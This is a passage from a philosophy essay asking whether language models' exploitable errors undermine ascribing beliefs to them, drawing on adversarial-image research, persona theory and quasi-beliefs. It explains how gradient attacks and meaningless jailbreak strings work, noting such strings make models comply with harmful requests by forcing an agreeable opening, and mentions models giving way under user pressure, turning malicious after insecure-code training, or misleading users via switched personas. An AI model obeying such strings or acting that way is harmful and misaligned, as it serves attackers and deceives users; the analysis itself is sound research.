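We have to decide what an ability includes before we can count an error against it. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs, but if belief requires this discomfort, a model without feelings has no beliefs, however well it reasons. If belief requires only simple assertions or choices that suit the situation, even a chess computer has beliefs. Some features that always accompany human beliefs may not be essential to belief, and it is hard to say which.

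The same problem arises for understanding a rhyme scheme, which could require only a correct definition, or also the ability to recognise examples, or also the ability to write them. GPT-4o meets the first requirement and often fails the others. Grzankowski and colleagues are right that we can't choose a requirement from its failures alone. But the problem affects defenders of models as much as critics, because defenders can save any claim by narrowing it, which makes it more accurate but means it predicts less. They can say that GPT-4 can decode ciphers, then that it can when the message is likely, and then that it can when the message is likely and the shift is 13 places.

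Descriptions of people also need to be narrow, as Wason's card puzzle showed. They still work because a short list of exceptions covers most of what a person gets wrong. By the same standard, dividing a model's abilities more finely is worthwhile if the finer description predicts enough extra answers to justify its length. If a model can define slant rhyme but judges only about three in four examples correctly, it is better to report both facts than to argue over whether it understands slant rhyme.

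## Errors that an adversary can find and use

Someone who knows how a language model was trained can predict some of its errors. An attacker can also search for an input that makes the model err and then use it at will, and nobody seems able to do this to a person so easily. This is the third challenge to premise 6, the claim that models' leaks do no more damage to a belief description than ours do. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Researchers have studied attacks on them for over a decade and have shown some of the same pictures to people.

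### How to make an adversarial image

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) start with a picture *i* that a network *f* classifies correctly and add a change *δ* to its pixels. They call the result adversarial if the network now gives a wrong category, so that *f*(*i* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*i*), and the change is no larger than a fixed small limit *ε*. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong category in advance. Wichmann and Geirhos got a standard network to label a photograph of bananas a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile without changing any pixel by more than 1 per cent of its range.

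An attacker who has the network's internal settings can calculate how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the score for "crocodile". This list of sensitivities is called the gradient. The attacker then shifts every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the score.

A simplified case shows why tiny shifts are enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small. A network can therefore be robust to nearly all accidental noise and still fail on noise that someone has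 chosen.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explains that an image made to fool one network often fools others too, and even gets the same wrong label from them. Researchers had first expected such an image to fool only the network it was made for. Some attacks also work with physical objects. Researchers designed patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

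### Whether illusions are the human equivalent

People who defend neural networks sometimes reply that human vision makes errors too, as illusions show. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, draw a close parallel between illusions and adversarial images. On their account, both give a system input unlike what it normally receives, so that a habit which usually helps causes an error. Scientists can also use both to learn how the system works.

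In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) thinks this reply plays down the problem. People recognise objects far more reliably than networks do, though not perfectly. Drawing a good illusion takes skill and effort, whereas an attacker can often make an adversarial image with a single step along the gradient. Borji also thinks evolution traded errors on a tiny fraction of possible scenes for great reliability elsewhere, while adversarial images are everywhere and could cause disasters.

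Wichmann and Geirhos add that an illusion needs a particular kind of figure. The Müller-Lyer effect needs lines with fins or something similar at their ends, and nobody can produce it in an arbitrary holiday photograph. By their definition, no known illusion is an adversarial image, and neither is an ambiguous picture such as the duck-rabbit. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of at most 1 per cent per pixel could make people see the bananas as a crocodile. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether this is true. To refute it, someone would have to show that people who look straight at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds choose "crocodile" over "banana".

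Borji, Wichmann and Geirhos are right that the familiar illusions don't meet the definition. But artists and psychologists found those illusions by hand, so they are poor evidence of what a computer search on human vision would find.

### Pictures computed to mislead people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried a version of that search. They couldn't calculate gradients for a brain, so they computed changes to pictures that fooled ten networks at once, hoping the changes would also fool people. They gave each network a filter that imitated the blur of the human eye. The changes, of up to 32 out of 255 brightness levels, were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still named the pictures correctly.

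Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same change added upside down, which keeps the size of the change the same but hardly affects networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 did worse on them than on the controls.

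In another condition neither answer was right. For example, the researchers altered a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", and people had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended answer more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to report the same experiment, puts the increase in errors over the control at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Wichmann and Geirhos object that people got only about 75 per cent of the unaltered pictures right at that speed, and that the two possible answers were always similar things, such as a spider and a snake.

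Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they showed two altered versions of one picture side by side and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. No pixel changed by more than 16 levels, and in some pictures none changed by more than 2. People picked the version the networks scored higher about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With the smallest changes in one experiment, they did so 52 per cent of the time. A network not used to make the pictures did so 85 per cent of the time.

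Even with changes of 16 levels, people made few mistakes when asked what a picture showed. Someone who picks one picture of an omelette as more catlike than another still believes that it shows an omelette. The changes therefore influenced people's forced guesses but not their beliefs.

The effects were much larger in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which used networks made more robust by training on adversarial images. The researchers limited the overall size of each change to a picture to a level at which random noise has almost no effect on people. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With changes computed on the robust networks, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per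 cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. The results changed little with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Changes computed on ordinary networks hardly affected people.

So people have sensitivities that no one knew about until a network helped find them. This doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, because the changes were larger than those for the bananas. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the limit that Gaziv and colleagues used corresponds to a typical change of about 8 per cent of the range, compared with at most 1 per cent.

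It is also unclear whether these viewers were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled people because the same people, given time, would name the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error whenever it differed from the category of the starting picture. If most people who look at an altered photograph of a dog for nearly a second see a bird, one could say that it has become a strange picture of a bird. Their beliefs would then match the picture, and there would be no error to excuse.

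### Whether anyone can foresee the wrong answer

On Dennett's view, an error does less damage when an observer can predict it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict the wrong labels that networks give. In eight experiments they showed people pictures that fool networks, and in most of the experiments they asked which label the machine had chosen. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently called a bagel or a pinwheel. When people had to choose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74 per cent of the time.

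Zhou and Firestone think that the usual comparison with illusions misses a distinction people make between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can likewise say that they only look unequal. An image classifier cannot express this distinction, because it can only give the best label on its list. If Zhou and Firestone are right, part of what looks like a bizarre false belief is a limit on what the network can report.

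Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed with the machine much less than it had seemed. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they matched the machine about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Dujmović and colleagues also ran their own experiment with ten of the pictures and four labels for each. The network had called one picture, a glowing orange curve, a volcano, and the rival labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With rivals like these, people chose the machine's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With random rivals, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time.

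People can therefore rule out absurd answers but usually can't say which plausible one the network will give. Zhou and Firestone left out the pictures with the smallest changes, and doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the best-known example, a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. An observer looking at pictures with such small changes has no warning that anything is wrong, while the attacker who made the changes knows how the network will respond.

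The errors may also make more sense than they seem to. Buckner describes experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images. The networks then classified ordinary photographs well, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that go with the wrong category in photographs, although people can't see them. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. Buckner thinks it is still open whether the patterns are real features of things or by-products of the method, like lens flare in a photograph.

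If they are real, a network that calls the altered panda a gibbon is responding to evidence, so its mistake would be more like a false belief than a malfunction. It is still a serious mistake, because the network gives more weight to evidence that someone planted than to the panda that fills the image.

### Unequal access

A defender can argue that models look more exploitable than people only because attackers have better access to them. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its gradients. Anyone else can copy it, send it thousands of variations of an input and start afresh after each one. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human vision provides no gradients. A person's answers also vary from one occasion to the next and depend on what she saw before, and she remembers the last attempt to trick her.

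Suppose an attacker could copy a careful accountant, memories included, and try to talk the copy into a fraudulent payment, restarting it from the same moment after each attempt. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50,000 attempts would be more than 99 per cent. The attacker could replay a successful attempt to check whether it was luck. If it worked every time, he could use it on the accountant herself, but she would still have beliefs about the company's money.

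Some experiments come close to this by searching on a stand-in for a person, as Gaziv and colleagues did with their toughened networks. In a similar study of decisions, published in 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained one network to imitate the choices people make in simple games, and a second network to manipulate the first. In one game, a player repeatedly chose between two options and the second network controlled when each paid out, although both had to pay equally often overall. When real people played against it, it steered them towards the option the researchers had chosen. A stand-in is never a perfect copy of a person, so such experiments probably underestimate what an attacker could do with direct access.

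The argument from unequal access shows that we don't know how exploitable people are, but it doesn't show that they are as exploitable as models. The best available comparison suggests that they are less exploitable. Gaziv and colleagues found that it typically took about twice as large a change to degrade people's answers as much as a toughened network's, and ordinary networks are much more fragile than toughened ones.

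Some attacks also need little access to the target model. Rajeev and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, made reasoning models more likely to get the answer wrong. They found such sentences by testing them on a cheaper model, and the sentences then worked on stronger ones. The same sentences worked on many different problems, so an attacker wouldn't have to search again each time. Schoolchildren do worse on word problems that include numbers they don't need, but it is hard to believe that a remark about cats would cause many adults to get a sum wrong. An experimenter could easily check this by giving people the same problems.

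Even where easier access explains why attackers find more usable errors in language models than in people, the difference still matters to anyone who has to rely on a model, because an attacker can query a public chat model all day but can't erase an accountant's memory of earlier attempts.

### Swindles, drugs and meaningless strings

Another argument is that the kind of influence matters more than the amount. A swindler works through his victim's beliefs. If a caller persuades a woman that he is from her bank and that thieves are emptying her account, it makes sense for her to move her money to the "safe" account he suggests. Her false belief explains what she does, so the swindle succeeds without any leak. The same is true of Dezfouli's players, who learned from payments timed by a network to mislead them.

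Models are open to influence of this kind too. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under adversarial pressure by challenging their answers to multiple-choice questions in eight ways. Some challenges gave the model something like a reason to reconsider, such as a user's claim that he was an expert or that most people agreed with him. Others gave none, such as calling the answer stupid. A judge also read the model's written reasoning, without the question, and said which option it reached. In two of the three model families tested, the reasoning often still supported the earlier answer when the model first gave way. Similarly, a shop assistant who gives in to a rude customer may still privately think that she herself was right, and we can predict that she will give in if we know that she wants to avoid a scene.

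Researchers have shown that strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader can override the behaviour developers trained into a chat model. No belief we could sensibly ascribe to the model would make such a string a reason to do anything. The remark about cats is a milder case, because the model can understand the remark, even though it is irrelevant to the sum.

Humans have beliefs, yet they are also open to influences that bypass their reasons. So the fact that a meaningless string can control a system doesn't show that the system never acted on beliefs. Alcohol can make a polite man insult his employer without giving him any new reason to do so. Flickering light can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and in 1997 a scene of flashing colours in a Japanese television cartoon sent several hundred children to hospital. The children saw the flicker, as they would have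 seen a written sentence, but it wasn't evidence of anything and they didn't act on it.

An attacker can aim the strings more precisely than drugs or flicker. Drugs and flicker are untargeted, in the terminology of adversarial images. They disrupt what a person does, but no drug makes her pay a particular sum into a particular account. At most it makes her easier to persuade, and the swindler still has to persuade her. An attacker can choose a string to get a particular kind of behaviour from a model, and the model may then behave competently. Nothing familiar in human life combines such precise control with a complete absence of reasons. The closest case is probably the targeted pictures of Gaziv and colleagues, which made people report an animal the researchers had chosen. However, those pictures changed what people saw, and what people said still fitted what they saw.

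The contrast is partly due to how models receive their inputs. An argument reaches a person through her ears and a drug through her blood, so we can usually tell persuasion from poisoning by the route. During a conversation, a chat model that handles only text receives everything that affects it as tokens, including arguments, evidence and whatever acts on it as a drug would act on us. We should therefore expect some text to affect a model without persuading it, whether or not the model has beliefs.

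The damage an adversarial string does to a belief description depends on how much of the description still works once the string takes effect. If the string makes a model stop declining requests that it normally declines, but the model still uses its knowledge correctly and follows the conversation, then its beliefs still predict most of what it writes. Only the description of its aims has to change, as it would for the drunk employee. Whether the string has acted on the character or on the network behind it, as a drink acts on an author, is a separate question. If the string makes the model write gibberish, the description fails for as long as the effect lasts, as a description of a person's beliefs does during a seizure.

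### Average error and worst-case error

Exploitability seems so damaging partly because people easily confuse average error with worst-case error. Average error weights each situation by how often it comes up. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x*, and *e*(*x*) is 1 when the description fails there and 0 when it doesn't, the average error is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) over all situations. Worst-case error is the largest value of *e*(*x*), however rare the situation. If a model can receive a million different questions, all equally common, and its belief description fails on exactly one, the description's average error is one in a million, but its worst-case error is 1, the highest possible.

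Someone who ascribes beliefs to a system to predict what it will do needs a low average error over the situations she expects to meet, but someone who puts it in charge of a vault needs a low worst-case error, because a thief will look for the one question that opens it. An error that an adversary can exploit therefore undermines trust in the system, but doesn't by itself show that the system lacks beliefs. Banks require two signatures on a large payment because a skilful swindler could deceive almost anyone, and nobody takes the rule to imply that the staff don't know what a payment is.

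The average error and the worst-case error can differ only while nobody is looking for the failure. An attacker who finds the one question on which the description fails will ask nothing else, so the average error over his conversations is also 1. A chat model that reads web pages and emails from strangers will probably encounter some text written to steer it, so anyone who wants to predict the model must allow for such text. The belief description then needs a clause saying that the model may behave differently after reading hostile text. That clause is short, but someone who can't recognise the text can't tell when the clause applies, so the attacker can predict the model better than its owner can.

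A philosopher who, like Schwitzgebel, thinks of belief as a set of dispositions might object that it doesn't matter how often a situation comes up. On this view, belief depends on what the system would do in a wide range of possible situations, and a network that calls one picture a banana would call a nearly identical one a crocodile. But the failures are a tiny share of the possible situations too. In the simplified case of the weighted sum, a chosen change moved the score almost 400 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, so nearly all the pictures close to the original would still get the label "banana". The pictures of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that a person's dispositions may have similar gaps.

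An attack can still count against a particular belief description when it shows that the system's successes depended on something other than what we supposed. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape. Several standard networks went by the texture between 57 and 83 per cent of the time. Borji thinks this reliance on texture partly explains why tiny changes fool such networks, since the changes leave shapes almost intact. If he is right, "it thinks there is a cat" was too generous a description of these networks, and "it detects fur of a certain kind" would have predicted more of their behaviour. The attack exposed the mistake, but an observer could also have found it by showing the network a cat with an unusual coat.

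The comparison with human error is least helpful for choosing precautions. Requiring two signatures protects a bank because a story that deceives one employee may not deceive the next. Two copies of one model share every weakness, and because adversarial inputs often work across models, a different model may not be a reliable second check either.

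## Placing the error in the model instead of the character

When a person makes a mistake that none of her beliefs or desires explains, we blame something inside her, such as I.G.'s stroke, and keep most of our description of her beliefs. People who describe chat models in terms of beliefs can do the same, but because the Assistant that answers a user is a character, they can also blame the network that produces the character's words.

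### An author and a character

Marks and colleagues make this move in their account of the persona selection model, which Anthropic published in February 2026. They start with networks that have had only pre-training. One of these completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To write such a story, a network has to track what both characters want and know. Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network, but think it makes sense to ascribe them to David and Linda. They treat the Assistant the same way as these characters.

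The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had drawn a similar distinction in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He thinks it is misleading to speak of a bare network's beliefs, because the network is entirely passive. In his view, talk of belief needs fewer caveats as engineers build the network into larger systems that do things, such as chatbots.

Marks and colleagues use the comparison with an author to explain mistakes that people rarely make, such as miscounting letters, giving the stock answer to an altered riddle, or saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at mathematics. They imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C, and offer three ways to understand the mistake:

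- The author knows the right figure and wants the character to get it wrong.
- The author couldn't write the character any better, perhaps because he also thinks that water boils at 50°C.
- The author isn't trying to portray the character at all. For example, he may be using the digits in the book to send a coded message.

Only the coded message would count against the persona selection model, because it is the only case where the author has stopped portraying the character. Marks and colleagues think that one of the other two explanations usually accounts for chat models' strange mistakes.

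Readers of fiction often attribute an inconsistency to the author instead of the character. Dr Watson has a bullet wound in his shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the second. Readers don't conclude that Watson was confused about where he had been shot, because Arthur Conan Doyle obviously forgot.

But blaming the author protects a description of a chat model less than it protects a description of Watson. A novelist who knows no Hungarian can tell us that her detective speaks it perfectly, even though she can't write his Hungarian lines. A chat model's user sees only the character's lines, with no narrator to state what the character knows. If the network can't count the letters in a word, nothing else makes it true that the Assistant knows how many there are. Blaming the network can protect a description of what the Assistant is trying to do, and Marks and colleagues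 claim little more than this. Their model predicts that the Assistant has human-like intentions, which the network carries out only as well as its abilities allow.

### The sum that was both wrong and right

Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its written reasoning that the sum was correct. In its answer, it first called the sum incorrect, then called it correct and apologised for the confusion.

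They trace this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess is that the network has two conflicting pictures of the Assistant. In one, the Assistant says no to such questions, perhaps because they are often trick questions. In the other, it is helpful and can do the arithmetic. An actor given contradictory stage directions might also perform unconvincingly, however hard he tried.

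They explain the miscounted letters differently, by saying that the network doesn't know the answer. Haiku's reasoning shows that the network can add 3 and 5, so here the error would be in its picture of the Assistant.

It is hard to say whether the Assistant ever believed the wrong answer. If the reasoning is the Assistant's own thinking, the Assistant got the sum right, misspoke and corrected itself, as a person might. If the reasoning is only a calculation the network makes before writing the Assistant's lines, the Assistant had no view until it spoke. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat their reasoning as something the Assistant does.

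*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay written in response to them, argues that some of a model's reasoning has nothing to do with any character. A model can write an answer, write "wait", write a different answer, and after a few rounds pick the best. This requires one mechanism to prevent repetition and another to compare the answers with the question. The character influences only which answers come up and which one wins. The essay offers this as a sketch of the simplest kind of reasoning, without experiments, and is mainly about future systems far more capable than people. But if the sketch is roughly right, some mistakes happen because a search stopped too soon, and attributing them to a character adds nothing to the explanation.

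### Strings that act on the author

Marks and colleagues also consider the meaningless strings that attackers compute to make models comply with harmful requests. They doubt that the network models the Assistant as someone who gives in when a request contains gibberish. They think the string exploits a bug in the network and disrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, roughly as getting an author drunk could change how a character behaves.

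The comparison still makes sense even though a drunk author writes everything badly and the model goes on to write fluent and relevant text, because the string only has to corrupt the opening words of the reply. The attackers searched for strings that made the reply begin with agreement, such as "Sure". People who say "sure" usually go on to help, so a network that continues the reply plausibly will write the rest of a helpful answer. Marks and colleagues note that models also tend to comply when somebody else has written an agreeable opening for them, even without a strange string.

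Alternatively, the string might change the character by leading the network to treat the gibberish as a sign that it is portraying someone more eager to please. In that case, a string should work on some characters and fail on others, whereas a bug in the network should affect them all.

### Whether any error could count against it

A careless defender could explain any wrong answer as a mistake that the author either intended or couldn't avoid, so no wrong answer on its own would count against the persona selection model. Defenders who attribute every failure to performance have the same problem.

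Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person or fictional character would count against their theory. They also describe cases in which the network seems to stop portraying the Assistant. In 2023, researchers found that a model told to repeat a word such as "company" eventually began to produce text resembling its training data. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with a long piece of computer code, apparently because the network treated the message as part of a program. A few exceptions like these don't refute the theory, but each one makes it less useful for predicting what a chat model will do. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

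Critics have also complained that the theory explains results only after the fact. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that someone who plants security holes in code is more likely than others to be malicious. One critic objected that if the model had stayed friendly, they could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. This objection is only partly fair, because the theory predicts that the training will make malice more common, and researchers can check that against the original model. The theory also explains why training on the same code did not make the model malicious when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then no longer a sign of bad character. Still, the critic is right that predictions made in advance would be worth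 more.

### Swapping the character

The author comparison makes a testable prediction about errors. One network can write for many characters, so an experimenter can ask different characters the same question. If the fault is in the network, every character should make the mistake, including those who should know the right answer. If the fault is in the character, or in how the network represents that character, the mistake should disappear when another character answers.

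Some errors clearly belong to a character. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also said that the United States has 38 states. That was true from 1876 to 1889, so we would expect this answer from someone living then. The table gives the predictions for this case and three others if the experimenter switches to a competent present-day character.

| Error | Where the fault would lie | After the switch |
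|---|---|---|
| Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" | The network | The error stays |
| Saying no to 3 + 5 = 8 | The network's picture of the Assistant | The error goes |
| Giving the United States 38 states | The character, who lives in the past | The error goes |
| Complying after a meaningless string | The network | The error stays |

The test can also divide the errors between the network and the character. Suppose the Assistant gets 30 of 100 altered riddles wrong, and the same network gets only eight wrong when it writes for a pedantic logician. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the network could solve the other 92, so at least 22 of the Assistant's 30 errors come from how the network writes the Assistant. The lowest error rate that any character achieves is an upper limit on the error rate caused by the network's inability to solve the riddles.

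Equal error rates aren't enough to show that the network is at fault, because two characters might get different riddles wrong. A measure of agreement, *κ*, which researchers use to compare models with people, would help here. It is 0 when two characters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they miss exactly the same riddles, so a fault in the network should give a value near 1. Suppose each character gets 30 per cent of the riddles wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the riddles. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, then *κ* = (0.94 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.86.

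An error may also persist because the new character's description had no effect on the model. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a model that experimenters describe as either fond of risk or averse to it. Its colour preferences should stay the same under both descriptions, but they would also stay the same if the descriptions had no effect. The experimenters therefore have to check that its decisions about risk change. Similarly, an experimenter who asks a model playing a logician to count letters should first check that it answers other questions differently as the logician than as the Assistant.

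A trait of the Assistant can also spread to text that isn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get a puzzle about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would have to help poison a city's water supply. The network completed the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In many versions of this experiment, the network before post-training usually gave each outcome about half the time. So an error that began with the Assistant might persist when the network writes as another character, and look like a fault in the network. Running the test on the network from before post-training would help to tell the two cases apart.

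Nobody seems to have run the whole test on the errors that made chat models notorious.

### What a change of character can reach

In the closest experiment, Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave 14 vision-language models clear photographs and told them they had poor sight, for example a visual acuity of 20/165. The description had no effect on how well any of them named the objects, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 98 to 99 per cent right. When Chen blurred the photographs instead, seven of the models lost as much accuracy as people did.

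If the network is like an author, its eyesight should stay the same whichever character is speaking. But a good author would have let a character with poor sight fail, and the models could estimate fairly well how blur affected people's answers. Of the explanations for the boiling water example, the closest is that the author couldn't write the character any better. Here, though, the network knew about poor sight, and that knowledge didn't affect what it wrote for a character who had it.

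Describing a character did change other answers. In a reading test, Chen showed every sentence at the same legible size and gave the supposed print size only as a number. Gemini, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol copied all the sentences correctly when they had no character to play. When Chen gave them the eye-chart results, contrast sensitivity and diagnoses of 56 real people with low vision, the models stopped reading at about the print size the eye-chart results suggested. But many of the real people read better or worse than their eye charts suggested. A simple statistical formula using the same three facts could partly predict which people read worse, but the models' answers did not clearly reflect this.

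Chen also asked the models to play colour-blind viewers and put 15 coloured caps in order of hue. A red-blind viewer should make mistakes on this test, but Gemini made the right kind in only two of 20 attempts and Claude in only seven. They usually made a green-blind viewer's mistakes instead.

The swap test is therefore more informative when an expert character answers correctly, because this shows that the network could already produce the answer. A wrong answer from a character whom the prompt describes as ignorant may show only what the network has learned about ignorant people. Researchers disagree about whether telling a model that it is an expert makes it more accurate. Chen's characters also came from a few sentences in a prompt, so the Assistant may have been playing a person with poor sight while remaining the Assistant. Characters that developers had trained into the network would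 make a better test.

### One organism and many voices

A swap test makes little sense for people. The lemonade boy's beliefs and his faulty arithmetic are in the same head, and nobody else uses them. Even if we blame the arithmetic, we still have to describe one boy who sometimes gives the wrong change. He can pretend to be worse at arithmetic than he is, but pretending can't make him better, and the same is true of a network. But the boy chose to pretend, and he still has beliefs and desires when he stops.

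It is an open question whether anything like that is true of a network. The views Marks and colleagues set out range from the network as an alien creature with its own goals, wearing the Assistant as a mask, to the network as something like an operating system, which runs its characters and has no goals. If the network has its own goals, some of the Assistant's errors may be deliberate, and a description of the Assistant's beliefs won't explain why the network made them. If it is like an operating system, then talk of an author who tries, forgets or doesn't know is a figure of speech. Explaining an error in terms of the author is then a design-stance explanation, like tracing miscounted letters to tokens.

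Contradictions are also easier to explain away if a model can play many characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that developers have trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play Alice, who knows about everything up to 2025 and lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case, the user is misled although neither character has lied.

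A defender could save any description in this way, by assigning each contradictory answer to a different character. But this doesn't always save bits, which Dennett's measure counts. Suppose a model answers the same question yes or no at random. If we say that one character believes yes and another believes no, we need one bit each time to record which character spoke, the same as we would need to record the answer itself. Bob is worth adding because we know in advance which questions he will answer. The nearest human case is the split-brain patient, whose choices an experimenter could predict from what each hemisphere had seen.

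### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed speaking of quasi-beliefs to avoid deciding whether a character, a network or anything else about a chat model really believes things. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable method, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether models have real beliefs. For example, a programmer can say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and expect it to use Linux commands, without deciding whether it really believes this.

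Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation and its memory, rather than to the model or the computers that run it. On this view, a model that gives different answers in two chats hasn't contradicted itself, because two quasi-agents have disagreed. This doesn't help with Haiku's contradiction about 3 + 5, which occurred within one reply. Chalmers accepts that a quasi-agent may have no quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is too inconsistent, but thinks a consistent core is enough for it to have many others. Clinicians take much the same approach to their patients' beliefs.

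One problem with the proposal is that it may apply to too many systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we could say ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, quasi-desired to know more about the person it was talking to. Congdon feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model isn't just a matter of degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to settle whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers could answer the point about ELIZA by adopting Bennett's unity condition, since a short list of rephrasing rules covers everything ELIZA did. His definition would then depend on a disputed view about when belief descriptions are legitimate, though only for quasi-beliefs.

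Another problem is that the word's meaning can shift. Someone who says "quasi-belief" to leave a question open may later seem to have said that models don't have real beliefs, which needs its own argument. Critics also complain that the prefix suggests a model's beliefs are all roughly like ours, when some may resemble ours closely and others hardly at all. They would prefer to list, subject by subject, what follows from saying that a model believes something. Such a list would closely resemble the one that suits the peaceful Capgras patient.

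Quasi-beliefs help with the realist's objection that we have better grounds for ascribing beliefs to people than to chatbots, because ascribing a quasi-belief doesn't require those grounds. But they don't help with premise 6, that models' leaks do no more damage to an intentional description than ours do. If a medical adviser keeps recommending amoxicillin to patients it says are allergic to penicillin, calling its belief a quasi-belief makes its next recommendation no easier to predict.
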